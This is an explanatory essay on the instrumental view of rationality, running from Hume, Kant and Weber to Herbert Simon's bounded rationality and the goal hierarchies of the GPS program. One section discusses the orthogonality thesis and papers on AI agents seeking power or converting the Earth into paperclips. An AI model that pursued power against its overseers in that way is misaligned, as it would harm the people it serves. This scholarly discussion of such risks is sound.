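# How early AI's instrumental view of rationality shaped later arguments about goals and intelligence

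## Reason as a means to given ends

The instrumental view of rationality holds that reason is a way of reaching goals that come from somewhere else, such as desire, upbringing, evolution, an employer or a programmer. The view is old in philosophy, and most economists came to work with some form of it. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first artificial intelligence programs in the 1950s, shared it. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the claim that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. The instrumental view has always had opponents, among them Max Horkheimer, who in 1947 attacked it for reducing reason to a tool.

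The underlying question, whether greater intelligence changes what an agent wants or only how well it gets what it wants, is much older than computers. A burglar who studies engineering for three years may become a better burglar, or he may lose his taste for burglary. Both things happen to people, and the dispute is over whether reason causes the change when the burglar reforms.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. If a man saves money to visit his daughter, her company is the final goal and the money is a means to it. Instrumental rationality is skill at choosing means to ends, whatever the ends are. Jonathan Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, gives the example of someone who has decided to give up smoking, who would be rational to stop buying cigarettes and irrational to take no steps at all.

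### Hume's answer

The best-known statement of the instrumental view comes from David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume argues that reason traces relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and relations of cause and effect between things, but that neither activity moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debts. The arithmetic guides what he does, but he must already want to pay. Hume infers that reason cannot resist a passion either, since only an opposite impulse could do that, and he concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

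On this account, a passion does not represent anything, so it cannot be true or false and cannot contradict reason. People call a passion unreasonable in only two cases: when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, and when the agent picks means that will not work. Outside those cases, even someone who would rather see the world destroyed than suffer a scratched finger has made no error of reasoning.

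In Hume's account, what an agent wants still changes constantly as it learns. A man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops longing for it once he is convinced that it is not. He loses that desire because he still wants something that tastes good. Hume also explains why people believe that reason sets their aims. Calm desires, such as benevolence or kindness to children, cause so little disturbance that people mistake them for conclusions of reason. So either the reformed burglar has corrected a false belief about what burglary would bring him, or one of his calm desires has grown stronger relative to a violent one.

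Hume may not have held the view now named after him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), many philosophers read him as a sceptic about practical reason altogether, because strictly speaking he criticises only false beliefs, never the choice of means. The philosopher John Broome illustrates the difference between this scepticism and an instrumental view of reason with a guest in a burning hotel. The guest knows that the window is the only way out and intends to live, but sits on the sill singing until the flames reach him. He believes nothing false, so on this reading Hume has no grounds to criticise him, yet he is clearly instrumentally irrational.

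Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, raise another difficulty for Hume's followers. "Take the means to your ends" is itself a norm, and it applies to people whether or not they care to follow it. Anyone who rejects objective norms as unscientific has to explain why they accept this one.

### Aristotle and Kant

Unlike Hume, Aristotle keeps ends within the reach of reason on either of two readings of his remark in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that "we deliberate not about ends but about means." His examples are that a doctor does not deliberate whether to heal, nor an orator whether to persuade. The remark sounds Humean, but most recent scholars do not take it at face value. They argue that deliberation includes working out what counts as the end, such as what a happy life consists of. Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation About Ends*, argues that Aristotle meant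 exactly what he wrote, but used "deliberation" narrowly, only for practical matters within our power. On this account, nature sets our ultimate ends, so we do not choose them, and a different part of the intellect grasps them.

In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes cleverness from practical wisdom. Cleverness is the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set, noble or bad. Practical wisdom requires cleverness and also a true view of which goals are worth pursuing. Wickedness distorts that view, so Aristotle concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

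Immanuel Kant concedes that skill can serve bad ends as well as good ones. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785, now usually called the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*), he writes that intelligence and wit can become extremely bad if the will that uses them is not good. He compares a physician's rules for curing a patient with a poisoner's rules for killing one, and says they have equal value as rules of skill because each serves its purpose perfectly. Kant calls such rules hypothetical imperatives, which tell you what to do if you want a certain thing. But he thinks reason also issues a categorical imperative, which he describes as valid without reference to any further end. It might require you, for example, to help a drowning stranger whatever you happen to want. On this view, a poisoner who ignores such commands is failing at reason, however skilled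 he is.

All three philosophers can therefore agree that a bad man may be very good at getting what he wants, but they disagree about whether reason can do more than help him get it.

### Weber and Russell

Mark Lutz (1994) argues in *Instrumental Rationality and the Human Dimensions* that Aristotle's full rationality included choosing ends wisely, but that since Thomas Hobbes and Hume reason has been reduced to calculation, a form suited to game theory. Kant and Max Weber, who both wrote after Hobbes and Hume, don't fit this account well.

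In *Economy and Society* (1922), the German sociologist Max Weber distinguished instrumentally rational from value-rational action. The instrumentally rational agent weighs means, ends and side effects against one another. The value-rational agent does something because he believes it is right or fitting in itself, whatever its chances of success, like a captain who stays on a sinking ship out of honour. Weber was classifying how people act and did not claim that reason could prove the captain's values correct, but he called both kinds of action rational. Later writers who borrow his term tend to leave out the value-rational kind. Wallace and Kiesewetter use *Zweckrationalität*, Weber's word for instrumental rationality, to mean the choice of means to ends given by human psychology.

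In *Human Society in Ethics and Politics*, Russell (1954) writes that reason means "the choice of the right means to an end that you wish to achieve" and has nothing to do with the choice of ends. He quotes Hume's line about the passions and fully endorses it. He was much less sure about ethics. The same book tries to build a moral theory on what people generally approve of, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Humean Wobble*, within a month of publication he declared "complete agreement" with A. J. Ayer, who held that moral judgements express feelings and state no facts.

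In *Some Remarks About Rationality*, the philosopher Max Black found Russell's definition clear but unsatisfactory. It makes Hitler eminently rational, given his ends and his efficiency in pursuing them. Russell could perhaps accept that and call Hitler rational but evil. Black's other example is harder to answer. A traveller buys tickets for two planes that leave at the same moment for different places. Each ticket is the right means to one of his ends. Calling the purchases irrational requires criticising the ends, if only for being incompatible, and the definition then loses its simplicity.

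One repair is to treat instrumental rationality as a demand only for coherence. Suppose a madman wants a nuclear war and knows which button would start it. He could make his intentions coherent either by pressing the button or by giving up his goal of war. On what philosophers call the wide-scope reading, rationality requires him to do one or the other but does not favour pressing the button.

Another repair is to consider all of an agent's ends together. A person may have to give up leisure for a career that matters more to them, and this judgement requires no outside standard. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, uses numbers to make such comparisons.

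### Two agents with the same beliefs

A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In decision theory, a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

Suppose Kant's physician and poisoner each have the same drug to give to the same patient. Both believe that a small dose gives the patient a 0.9 probability of recovery and a 0.1 probability of death, and that a large dose gives him a 0.2 probability of recovery and a 0.8 probability of death. The physician assigns recovery a utility of 10 and death a utility of −10, and the poisoner assigns the reverse.

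| | Small dose | Large dose | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8 | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−10) = −6 | Small |
| Poisoner | 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 10 = −8 | 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 10 = 6 | Large |

Neither has made a mistake. A blood test then shows them both that this patient breaks the drug down unusually fast, which reverses the effects of the two doses. The large dose cures him with probability 0.9, and after the small one his illness kills him with probability 0.8. With this knowledge, the physician switches to the large dose and the poisoner to the small one, although their utilities have not changed.

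In the model, one can change an agent's beliefs without changing its utilities, or the reverse. Decision theory does place some limits on preferences. It normally requires them to be transitive, for instance, so that whoever prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. But such rules constrain the pattern of an agent's preferences and hardly restrict their content, so the theory can accommodate, in Black's words, "any constellation of values, however bizarre".

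The example cannot show that ability and wants are separate in every real mind, because whoever writes down the model separates them at the start. The table leaves out how a real poisoner learned his pharmacology, quite possibly from people who wanted their patients to live, and how his own wants may have shifted over those years.

How far learning could reshape a real agent's final goals depends partly on how belief connects with motivation. The Humean theory of motivation is the view that beliefs alone never move an agent to act and that some desire is always needed. The belief that the kitchen is on fire sends you to the door only because you want not to burn. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants: if torturing a cat for fun is wrong, it stays wrong in a town where everybody enjoys it. Motivational internalism is the view that whoever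 sincerely judges an act right is thereby moved, at least somewhat, to do it. An internalist who meets a man who calls giving to famine relief right, and feels no pull whatever towards giving, will doubt that he means it. (Philosophers also use "internalism" for a view about reasons: that people have reason to do only what connects with motivations they already have.)

Moral realism alone does not tie intelligence to good behaviour, since a very intelligent agent might know the moral truth and not care. If motivational internalism is also true, an agent that came to accept moral truths would have some motivation to act on them. The Humean theory makes this link between intelligence and good behaviour harder to defend, because it holds that a new belief can motivate action only in combination with a desire.

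### Definition, possibility and forecast

People who argue about intelligence and goals often confuse three claims that need different support. The first, that intelligence is skill at choosing means, is a definition. It can be more or less useful, or close to ordinary speech, but no experiment can refute it. The second, that a mind could have enormous skill of this kind and want only to count grains of sand, is a claim about which minds are possible, and it might be false. The third, that the minds people build will have goals like that, is a forecast, and whether it comes true depends on how people build them.

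The definition may leave out the habit of questioning one's own aims, but great skill at planning might still turn out to need it. Similarly, a dictionary can define "horse" without mentioning weight, but a horse of ten thousand tonnes would collapse. Even if great skill at planning is possible without that habit, that would not make it likely.

*Architectural Wisdom* (2026), a proposal for governing AI systems, shows how easily claims about the definition of intelligence blur with claims about how capable minds behave. It defines intelligence as accepting a goal and optimising within it, and wisdom as asking whether the goal deserves to be optimised, a distinction close to Aristotle's between cleverness and practical wisdom. It then considers the objection that a truly intelligent agent would look further ahead, consider the people affected and avoid irreversible loss, because all this helps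 with any goal. It replies by appealing to its definition and to Bostrom's claim that intelligence and final goals are logically independent. But the objection is about what capable minds would in fact do, and whether foresight and consideration for others come with ability does not depend on how "intelligence" is defined.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes the opposite position. It calls scenarios like Bostrom's highly unrealistic, in which an AI pursues paperclip production until it has turned the whole Earth, including people, into paperclips. The paper argues that knowledge and values evolved together in living things, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This argument counts against Bostrom's scenario as a forecast, to the extent that engineers make minds in a way similar to evolution. It counts much less against the orthogonality thesis, which the paper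 itself words as a claim that such a mind is possible "in theory".

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes more modest use of the thesis, taking it to mean roughly that great skill at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare or a dislike of power. The paper argues that if agents with most possible final goals would tend to seek power, builders should not be extremely confident, before they deploy a capable new agent, that it will be an exception. A claim of possibility can add little more to a forecast, because any stronger conclusion requires knowing how the machine gets its goals.

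## Simon's bounded rationality

In 1934 and 1935 Herbert Simon, then a student at the University of Chicago, studied how Milwaukee's school board and public works department jointly ran the city's playgrounds. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled that the heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on what the recreation programme was for, yet argued continually about how to divide the money between physical maintenance and play supervision. According to his economics books, they should have compared what an extra dollar would achieve in each use, but nobody had any way of measuring it. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green oasis in a crowded grey city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children could play together with adult help.

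Simon spent much of the next two decades on the question of how people choose rationally in circumstances like these. His answer was bounded rationality, which is rational choice by an agent with limited information and computing power. Such an agent usually satisfices, meaning it takes an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. This was a serious break with the economics of his time, but Simon rejected only the assumption that rational agents maximise. He still assumed that their goals come from outside reason.

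### Facts and values in an organisation

*Administrative Behavior* (1947), which grew out of Simon's doctoral thesis, describes organisations through the decisions their members make. Simon breaks each decision down into factual premises, which concern how things are, and value premises, which concern how things ought to be, regardless of how certain anyone is of them. *Herbert A. Simon* (Simonsen, 1994), a lecture note on the book, repeats its example of a park foreman who chooses among cutting grass, planting, mending roads and clearing up. His factual premises are budgets, work methods and unit costs, and his value premises are the standards of appearance, cleanliness and recreational use that legislation and society set for him.

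Simon took the philosophy behind this division from logical positivism, which had reached Chicago from Vienna. The positivists held that a statement is about the world only if observation could in principle support it or count against it. The foreman can measure whether one mower costs less per acre than another, but not whether the city ought to care about tidy lawns. According to Dubnick (2018), in *Demons, Spirits, and Elephants*, Simon attended courses on logic by Rudolf Carnap, one of the movement's leaders. Spender (2024), in *Simon and Knight*, adds that he cited *Language, Truth and Logic* by the philosopher A. J. Ayer.

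Hume had also separated reason from ends, but he argued from how people are motivated, while Simon argued from what can be tested. On its own, Simon's argument shows only that observation cannot establish a final goal. Kant could have agreed, since he thought that the commands of reason do not depend on observation. To rule out Kant's view, Simon needed the stronger positivist doctrine that a sentence which is neither testable nor true by definition has no factual content. Few philosophers now hold that doctrine in its strict form, and Dubnick observes that logical positivism lost its influence in the social sciences long ago.

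Most ends that people pursue at work are means to further ends, so Simon arranged them in a hierarchy. Each goal is an end for the levels below it and a means for the levels above. A foreman mows to keep the park tidy, his department keeps it tidy to attract visitors, and the city wants visitors for the sake of their health or pleasure. Whether mowing attracts visitors is a factual question, but evidence cannot settle the choice of final ends. TheorizeIt's *Administrative behavior, theory of* summarises Simon's position as the view that only fiat or consensus can validate a choice of ends. Simon gave final responsibility for objectives to the legislature in a public agency, and to the directors and ultimately the stockholders in a company. An employee who identifies with the organisation uses its objectives instead of his own when making decisions at work.

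According to Spender, Simon also held that two people with the same skills, objectives, values and knowledge would rationally decide on the same course of action. An administrator who wants different decisions should therefore change the premises that people work from. In these terms, Kant's physician and poisoner share their factual premises but differ in one value premise.

### The dispute over separating them

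The separation met resistance before the book came out. Two of Simon's examiners, Jerome Kerwin and Herman Finer, had trouble with what he called his stubborn positivism. A third, the philosopher Charner Perry, was the committee's sharpest critic. Frank Knight, the dominant figure in Chicago economics, had already written in a 1939 review of a book by Russell that nobody could consistently maintain a sharp distinction between facts and values.

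The best-known opponent was Dwight Waldo, a political scientist whose book *The Administrative State* appeared a year after Simon's. Waldo thought the distinction was more logical than real. He also feared that people would turn a tool of analysis into a programme of action and treat means as unrelated to ends.

For Simon, the efficient choice between two options of equal cost is the one that achieves more of the organisation's objectives. Waldo replied in 1952 that efficiency was not neutral between values, and that anyone who built a science of administration around it while calling it neutral was committed to nihilism, at least if they followed their own prescription. In Milwaukee, a manager who chose to report acres mown per dollar would have decided the quarrel in favour of lawns before anyone discussed it. Simon had partly anticipated the objection, conceding in his book that the criterion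 of efficiency neither solves nor avoids the problem of comparing different values.

Simon's published reply to Waldo, in the exchange *Development of Theory of Democratic Administration* (Simon, Drucker and Waldo, 1952), was less conciliatory. Waldo had remarked that Simon's outstanding work came when he ignored his own methodology. Simon answered that a scientist should not feel flattered to hear that his conclusions are good but do not follow from his premises. He complained that Waldo had defined none of his key terms, and said that the "unrigor" of political theory would earn a failing grade in an elementary logic course. These may have been fair criticisms of Waldo's prose, but they did little to show that facts and values can be separated in a real decision.

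Simon gives a better defence in *Administrative Behavior*. He admits that analysing a decision by means and ends does not successfully separate its factual elements from its value elements. "Keep the park tidy", for example, combines a preference with a guess about what tidiness will achieve. He therefore proposes analysing decisions in three steps: list the alternatives, work out the consequences of each, and compare those consequences by how much one values them. The second step deals with facts and the third with values. The foreman need not experience his decisions in three steps for this analysis to apply.

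In 1962 Herbert Storing, another Chicago political scientist, published an 86-page critique. He agreed with Simon that common sense alone gives an inadequate understanding of administration, but argued that Simon's attempt to replace it with a scientific language had failed and added to the confusion. Simon never replied, though in his autobiography he called the critique an egregious case of unsympathetic reading. Diamantopoulos (2007) still raised the objection after both men had died, arguing that it is almost impossible to strictly separate the ethical and factual aspects of a decision.

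Some of Simon's own research helps his critics. In 1958 he and his colleague Dearborn used data on how executives had read a case study of a company. Sales and accounting executives mostly identified a sales problem, while manufacturing executives saw a problem of internal organisation. If people's work affects which facts they notice, their purposes have already shaped the factual premises they reason from. This is good evidence that people mix facts and values when they think. Simon's separation of the two therefore describes office reasoning rather badly, but it still works well for checking an argument. "Sales fell by a tenth" does not entail "we ought to sell more", and a manager can accept the first and reject the second without contradiction.

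Simon later played the quarrel down. In 1995, when he received an award named after Waldo, he said that the two had merely had different priorities. But he did not change his position, and Simon (1997) kept the original text of *Administrative Behavior* intact in the fourth edition because there was "essentially nothing in it that I wish to retract".

### The 1955 model

Simon's three steps are an ideal that no park department could carry out. People know only fragments of what will follow from their choices. They cannot fully anticipate how they will value an outcome once it arrives, and they think of only a few of the possible alternatives. *Administrative Behavior* pointed this out, but as Simon said in his Nobel lecture, it treated bounded rationality mostly as a residual category, whatever falls short of omniscience. He still needed a positive account of how a limited agent chooses.

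He gave one in 1955. Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, starts with the elements that theories of choice generally use:

- A is the set of alternatives open to the agent. Å is the part of A that the agent actually considers.
- S is the set of possible outcomes. Sₐ is the set of outcomes that might follow from a particular alternative a.
- V(s) is the pay-off, or utility, of outcome s.
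- Pₐ(s) is the probability that s will happen if the agent chooses a.

An agent can use these elements to choose by one of three classical rules. Under the max-min rule, the agent assumes that every alternative will lead to its worst outcome and chooses the one whose worst outcome is best, maximising the minimum of V(s) over Sₐ. Under the probabilistic rule, it chooses the alternative with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of V(s)Pₐ(s) over Sₐ. The certainty rule applies when each alternative has a single known outcome, and the agent chooses the one with the largest pay-off.

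Suppose a man can sell his house in three ways, and his pay-off is the price. An auction would bring either $10,000 or $24,000, with equal probability. A neighbour offers a guaranteed $15,500 and a cousin a guaranteed $16,000. Under the max-min rule, he sells to his cousin, because the auction might bring only $10,000. Under the probabilistic rule, he chooses the auction, because its expected price is $17,000. If he knew the auction would bring $24,000, he would also choose it under the certainty rule.

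All of these rules are hard to apply because the seller has to know what could happen, attach a pay-off to each possibility and rank them all consistently. For the probabilistic rule, he also needs the probabilities. Simon wrote that there was "a complete lack of evidence" that people do or can perform such computations in situations of any complexity. He acknowledged that his alternative also rested on casual observation, and he didn't try to establish how often people use it.

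His main simplification is to let the pay-off take only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. In his own example, a seller regards $15,000 as an acceptable price for his house. The search then has two stages:

1. Find a set S′ of outcomes that are all satisfactory, here any sale at $15,000 or more.
2. Look for an alternative whose possible outcomes all lie inside S′.

The auction fails this test because one of its two possible prices is too low. The neighbour and the cousin both pass it. Since people usually examine alternatives one after another, the seller takes whichever of the two he comes to first. If that is the neighbour, he gets $500 less than he could have.

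Simon anticipated the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000 even if both are very satisfactory. One of his answers is that offers often arrive in sequence, so the seller must accept or refuse each one before seeing the next. Another is that the two-valued pay-off may be a fair approximation when extra money matters less to the seller as the price rises.

The first answer only moves the problem to the acceptance price, since somebody still has to decide on $15,000. An appendix to the paper derives the best acceptance price, which on any given day equals the amount the seller can expect if he does not sell that day and sets his later prices optimally. He can calculate it by working backwards from the last day. Suppose he is sure of getting $12,000 on that day, and on each earlier day the best offer is equally likely to be $10,000 or $20,000. On the second-to-last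 day he should refuse anything under $12,000, so before seeing that day's offer he can expect half of $20,000 plus half of $12,000, or $16,000. The best acceptance price on the third-to-last day is therefore $16,000.

The arithmetic is simple, but it requires the probability of every offer on every remaining day, which few sellers know. Simon's seller starts with a high price, watches what people offer, and adjusts the price until someone meets it, without calculating any probabilities.

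In chess, Simon gives a position the value 1 if White can force a win, 0 if White can force only a draw, and −1 if Black can force a win. At his twentieth move, White has in mind some positions that he might reach by the thirtieth and would recognise as clearly won. He finds a move that seems to lead to one of them and then checks Black's replies. If Black can escape, White drops the move and tries another. With roughly thirty possible moves at each turn, eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. When Simon searched in this way from two middle-game positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each.

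Two positions are a small sample, and the saving depends on how well the player judges positions. If he recognises few of the won positions, he will not find a move this way. In a draft of the paper for the RAND Corporation, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1953) adds that an attacker who has not calculated everything may count a position as won when his opponent can defend it. The defender's job is to find such mistakes.

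Simon's 1955 paper does not use the word "satisficing", which he introduced a year later. When the political scientist Edward Banfield complained in 1957 that the new idea undermined the practical maximising of *Administrative Behavior*, Simon answered that satisficing had been implicit there, and that men satisfice because they "have not the wits to maximize". Spender dislikes this remark because it still defines human reason by its distance from a perfect knowledge that may be unattainable even in principle. The remark is still revealing because it places the limitation in the agent's wits and not in his goals. A cleverer seller would get a better price for his house without wanting anything different.

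Satisficing and maximising are also closer in practice than the terms suggest. Simon's Nobel lecture explains that one can satisfice by finding either the best solution for a simplified world or a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one. He had helped develop a method of the first kind for factories that hold stocks to keep production and employment steady when demand fluctuates. The method assumes that all the cost functions are quadratic, which makes the best rule for setting production linear and easy to compute. The rule is optimal for the assumed costs and may be good enough for the actual ones. In both kinds of satisficing, the company supplies the aim of reasonable costs, and the method does not examine it.

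### What can change in the model

Simon opens the 1955 paper by listing what models of choice commonly take as given: the alternatives, the relationships that determine the pay-offs, and the agent's preference-orderings among pay-offs. He says these constraints are "not themselves the objects of rational calculation". Much of the paper then loosens the first two. An agent that finds nothing satisfactory among the alternatives it is considering can search for others, and it can gather information about which outcomes an alternative might bring. Simon once gave students and friends a problem in which one option could lead to either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the odds. They were extremely reluctant to choose from the options he allowed them and tried to invent safer ones.

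The paper gives preferences no comparable treatment, although it lets some related things change. The clearest example is the aspiration level, the line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory, which Simon borrowed from the psychologist Kurt Lewin and others. The level rises when the agent finds satisfactory alternatives easily and falls when it doesn't, so that something eventually becomes acceptable. A more persistent agent keeps its standards for longer and widens its search instead. A seller who comes down from $15,000 to $13,000 after a month without visitors has lowered his aspiration because he now expects to get less, but he still prefers more money to less.

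Pay-offs with several parts are harder to fit into this picture. Simon complains that the classical theory "does not tolerate the incomparability of oranges and apples", because it requires a single scale. Someone comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige and have no common measure for them. Simon instead lists the pay-offs separately as V₁, V₂ and so on, and gives each its own minimum, k₁, k₂ and so on. A job is satisfactory if every Vᵢ is at least as large as its kᵢ, so the person doesn't have to decide how many dollars a sunny winter is worth. The same method works for a group whose members want different things, with one pay-off for each member.

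If no job meets all four minimums, the applicant has to lower at least one, and he may give up the sunshine and hold out for prestige. The model doesn't specify which minimum should fall first, and he may have started without a ranking that settled it. The outcome of his search therefore helps determine which of his values he acts on. Someone who thinks reason can judge ends could fairly call the choice between sunshine and prestige a judgement of that kind. Simon treats it as an adjustment forced by experience. His model works without assuming that the applicant reasons about the choice, but it doesn't show that he cannot.

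In one passage Simon goes further and lets the consequences of a choice change the pay-off function itself, since an organism does not know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten some. He leaves this out of the formal model. Followers of Hume could accept the cheese example, which reverses Hume's own case of a person who stops wanting a fruit on learning that it isn't delicious. To challenge the instrumental view, the paper would need a case in which someone came to want a new thing for its own sake by thinking about it, and it contains none.

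Simon thought his definitions might be useful to engineers as well as economists. He wrote that a computer given a comprehensive intelligence test would score as a genius on some factors and a moron on others, and that a survey of possible definitions of rationality might suggest how to build machines that did better on the factors where computers were weak.

### *Reason in Human Affairs*

By the time Simon published *Reason in Human Affairs* in 1983, he had softened his positivism enough to call himself a logical empiricist, but he held his view of reason as firmly as before. In the book he calls reason "wholly instrumental" and says it can serve bad goals as well as good ones.

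The argument is now mainly about the premises that reasoning needs, rather than verification. In a passage that Spender places at the head of his chapter, Simon writes that reason can start work only after it has received some premises, including at least one set of "should's" and one set of "is's". For example, someone might say that the city should mow the park because it should provide recreation, and that it should provide recreation because it should look after people's health. Each justification contains another "should", and logic alone cannot supply the first.

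This is correct, but it does not establish that reason is wholly instrumental. Simon says that the regress affects the "is's" as well. Logic cannot supply its own first facts, yet nobody infers that reason cannot help determine what is true about parks. Observation provides starting points, and reasoning leads us to reject some of them when they conflict. A moral realist can describe ethics in much the same way, with considered moral judgements as the starting points. To block this reply, Simon has to deny that such judgements give us any access to moral truth. The regress does not justify this denial, and the strongest support he ever had for it was the positivism he had since moderated.

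The same book proposes reading Hitler's *Mein Kampf* analytically, as if preparing for a debate. Simon picked it because agreement was unlikely to make his readers less critical. Most of what Hitler presents as fact, such as his claims about the Jews and about economic conditions in Europe, is false. Simon thought the book persuaded people because its anger matched beliefs and values many Germans already held, and that its heated language kept them from checking the evidence. He advised readers to examine premises and inferences with special care whenever a writer argues with passion and invective, above all when they share the writer's feelings.

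Much of *Mein Kampf* therefore fails by purely instrumental standards, because someone who acts on wild falsehoods is reasoning badly whatever his aims are. This partly answers Max Black's complaint that Russell's definition makes Hitler eminently rational. But correcting the false claims leaves the value premises in place, including the supreme importance of the German nation. Reason in Simon's sense can show what those premises imply and whether they conflict with anything else their holder cares about. If they don't, it gives no further grounds for objection, and a better-informed Hitler with the same aims would count as rational by this standard.

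## Goals in the programs of Newell and Simon

Simon and Allen Newell wrote the Logic Theorist with J. C. Shaw, a programmer at the RAND Corporation. The program proved theorems in elementary logic from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. It found proofs for 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter. In late 1955 and early 1956, before they had the program running on a machine, Simon and Newell carried out its steps by hand. KubeDojo's *The Logic Theorist and GPS*, a history of this work, dates the program's presentation at a symposium on information theory to 10 September 1956.

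The Logic Theorist mostly worked backwards. Given a theorem, it searched for a simpler statement from which the theorem would follow, then tried to prove that statement. It could therefore generate new problems, each as a step toward proving the theorem a user had entered.

### The General Problem Solver

Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw first developed the General Problem Solver, or GPS, in 1957 to separate their problem-solving method from logic, so that one program could handle many kinds of task. O'Reilly's *GPS*, a chapter from a programming textbook, describes the ambition as one program that would solve every kind of problem, provided that someone described the problem to it in a suitable form.

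GPS mainly used means-ends analysis, which finds a difference between the present state and the goal and chooses an operation to reduce it. Newell and Simon illustrated it with a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is distance, which his car can reduce. But the car won't start without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the people there don't know he needs one, so he looks for a telephone.

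Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, documents one version of the program. It works on objects, such as logical formulas or arrangements of people on two river banks. An operator is a permitted way of turning one object into another. A difference is a respect in which two objects fail to match, such as the order of their parts, and a table of connections lists the operators that may reduce each difference. GPS has a separate method for each of three types of goal:

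- To transform object A into object B, the program compares them part by part. If they match, it has finished. Otherwise it creates the goal of reducing the difference it has found. Once that has produced a new object A′, it creates the goal of transforming A′ into B.
- To reduce a difference between A and B, it looks up the difference in the table of connections. It picks an operator that it has not yet tried and that passes a quick test of feasibility, and creates the goal of applying that operator to A.
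- To apply an operator to A, it compares A with the form that the operator requires. If A fits, the program produces the new object. If not, it creates the goal of reducing the difference between A and the required form.

Because these goals create one another, a single problem can grow into a large tree of subgoals. Newell's guide follows GPS through a small one. The program has to turn "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". Let R stand for "it is raining", P for "Peter is at home" and Q for "Queenie is at home". The first formula then means that it is raining and that, if Peter is not at home, Queenie is. The second means that Queenie or Peter is at home and it is raining. Most people can see after a moment that these amount to the same thing. GPS needed ten goals:

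| Goal | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transform "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R" | R is on the wrong side |
| 2 | Reduce this difference in position | The table suggests swapping the two sides |
| 3 | Apply the swap | "(not-P implies Q) and R" |
| 4 | Transform the new formula into the target | The left part has "implies" where the target has "or" |
| 5 | Reduce this difference in connective | The table suggests replacing "A implies B" with "not-A or B" |
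| 6 | Apply the replacement to the left part | "(P or Q) and R" |
| 7 | Transform the new formula into the target | P and Q are in the wrong order |
| 8 | Reduce this difference in position | The table suggests a swap |
| 9 | Apply the swap to the left part | "(Q or P) and R" |
| 10 | Transform the new formula into the target | No difference remains |

When the program achieves goal 10, it has also achieved goals 7, 4 and 1, so it stops. Before pursuing goal 5, it compared the difference in connective with the earlier difference in position, and it went ahead because the new difference ranked as smaller. This ranking is part of the information that a programmer supplies for each kind of task.

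GPS rejected no subgoals in this run, but it rejected several on a harder problem. In *GPS*, Newell and Simon (1961) compared the program's trace on that problem with the words of an engineering student who thought aloud while working on it. The problem was to turn "(R implies not-P) and (not-R implies Q)" into "not (not-Q and P)".

GPS first finds that the target contains no R and creates the subgoal of deleting R. One rule allows it to keep either half of an "and" formula and drop the other. It keeps the left half, "R implies not-P", and tries to transform that into the target. But the left half contains no Q, so the next subgoal would be to add Q. GPS ranks adding a letter as harder than deleting one, so it rejects this subgoal and goes back to deleting R. It next keeps the right half, which contains no P, and rejects the subgoal of adding P for the same reason. On its third attempt, it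 picks a rule that would merge the two halves. That rule requires an "or" in each half, so GPS tries to replace each "implies".

The student also thought of dropping one half, but decided against it because he would lose either the P or the Q. He then looked for a way to get rid of the implications, and found the same replacement and merging rules as GPS. But he replaced both implications at once, while GPS dealt with them one at a time. He then remarked that he should have replaced only the left one and went back to do that, a correction that had no counterpart in GPS.

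The match is impressive for 1961, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Newell and Simon say in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976) that many of the basic mechanisms of GPS came from careful analysis of what people said while solving problems, so some agreement was to be expected. The experimenters had also given the student his problem, so the comparison tests how well GPS imitates someone pursuing an assigned aim. It does not show how people come to have aims or abandon them.

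### The top goal

GPS creates its own subgoals, but a person supplies the goal at the top of the tree. In GPS-2-2, a separate part of the program, which Newell calls the Experimenter, converts the problem into internal form and starts the problem solver on it. In the example about the rain, this preparation took most of the 35,592 processing cycles that ran before the trace began.

Newell defines a goal as a collection of information that describes a desired state of affairs, the means of attaining it and the history of earlier attempts. The record of each subgoal also links to the goal above it, so the program stores what the subgoal is for. For example, the program swaps the two sides of a formula to reduce a difference in position, and it reduces that difference to transform the formula. When the program is working on the top goal, the memory cell that would name a higher goal holds a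 symbol meaning that none exists.

Simon's parks department had a similar hierarchy of goals, with a legislature at the top. In GPS, the person who types in the problem is at the top. The likeness is close, but a tree of subgoals is also an obvious way to organise a search, so the likeness alone is weak evidence that Newell and Simon copied the theory of organisations.

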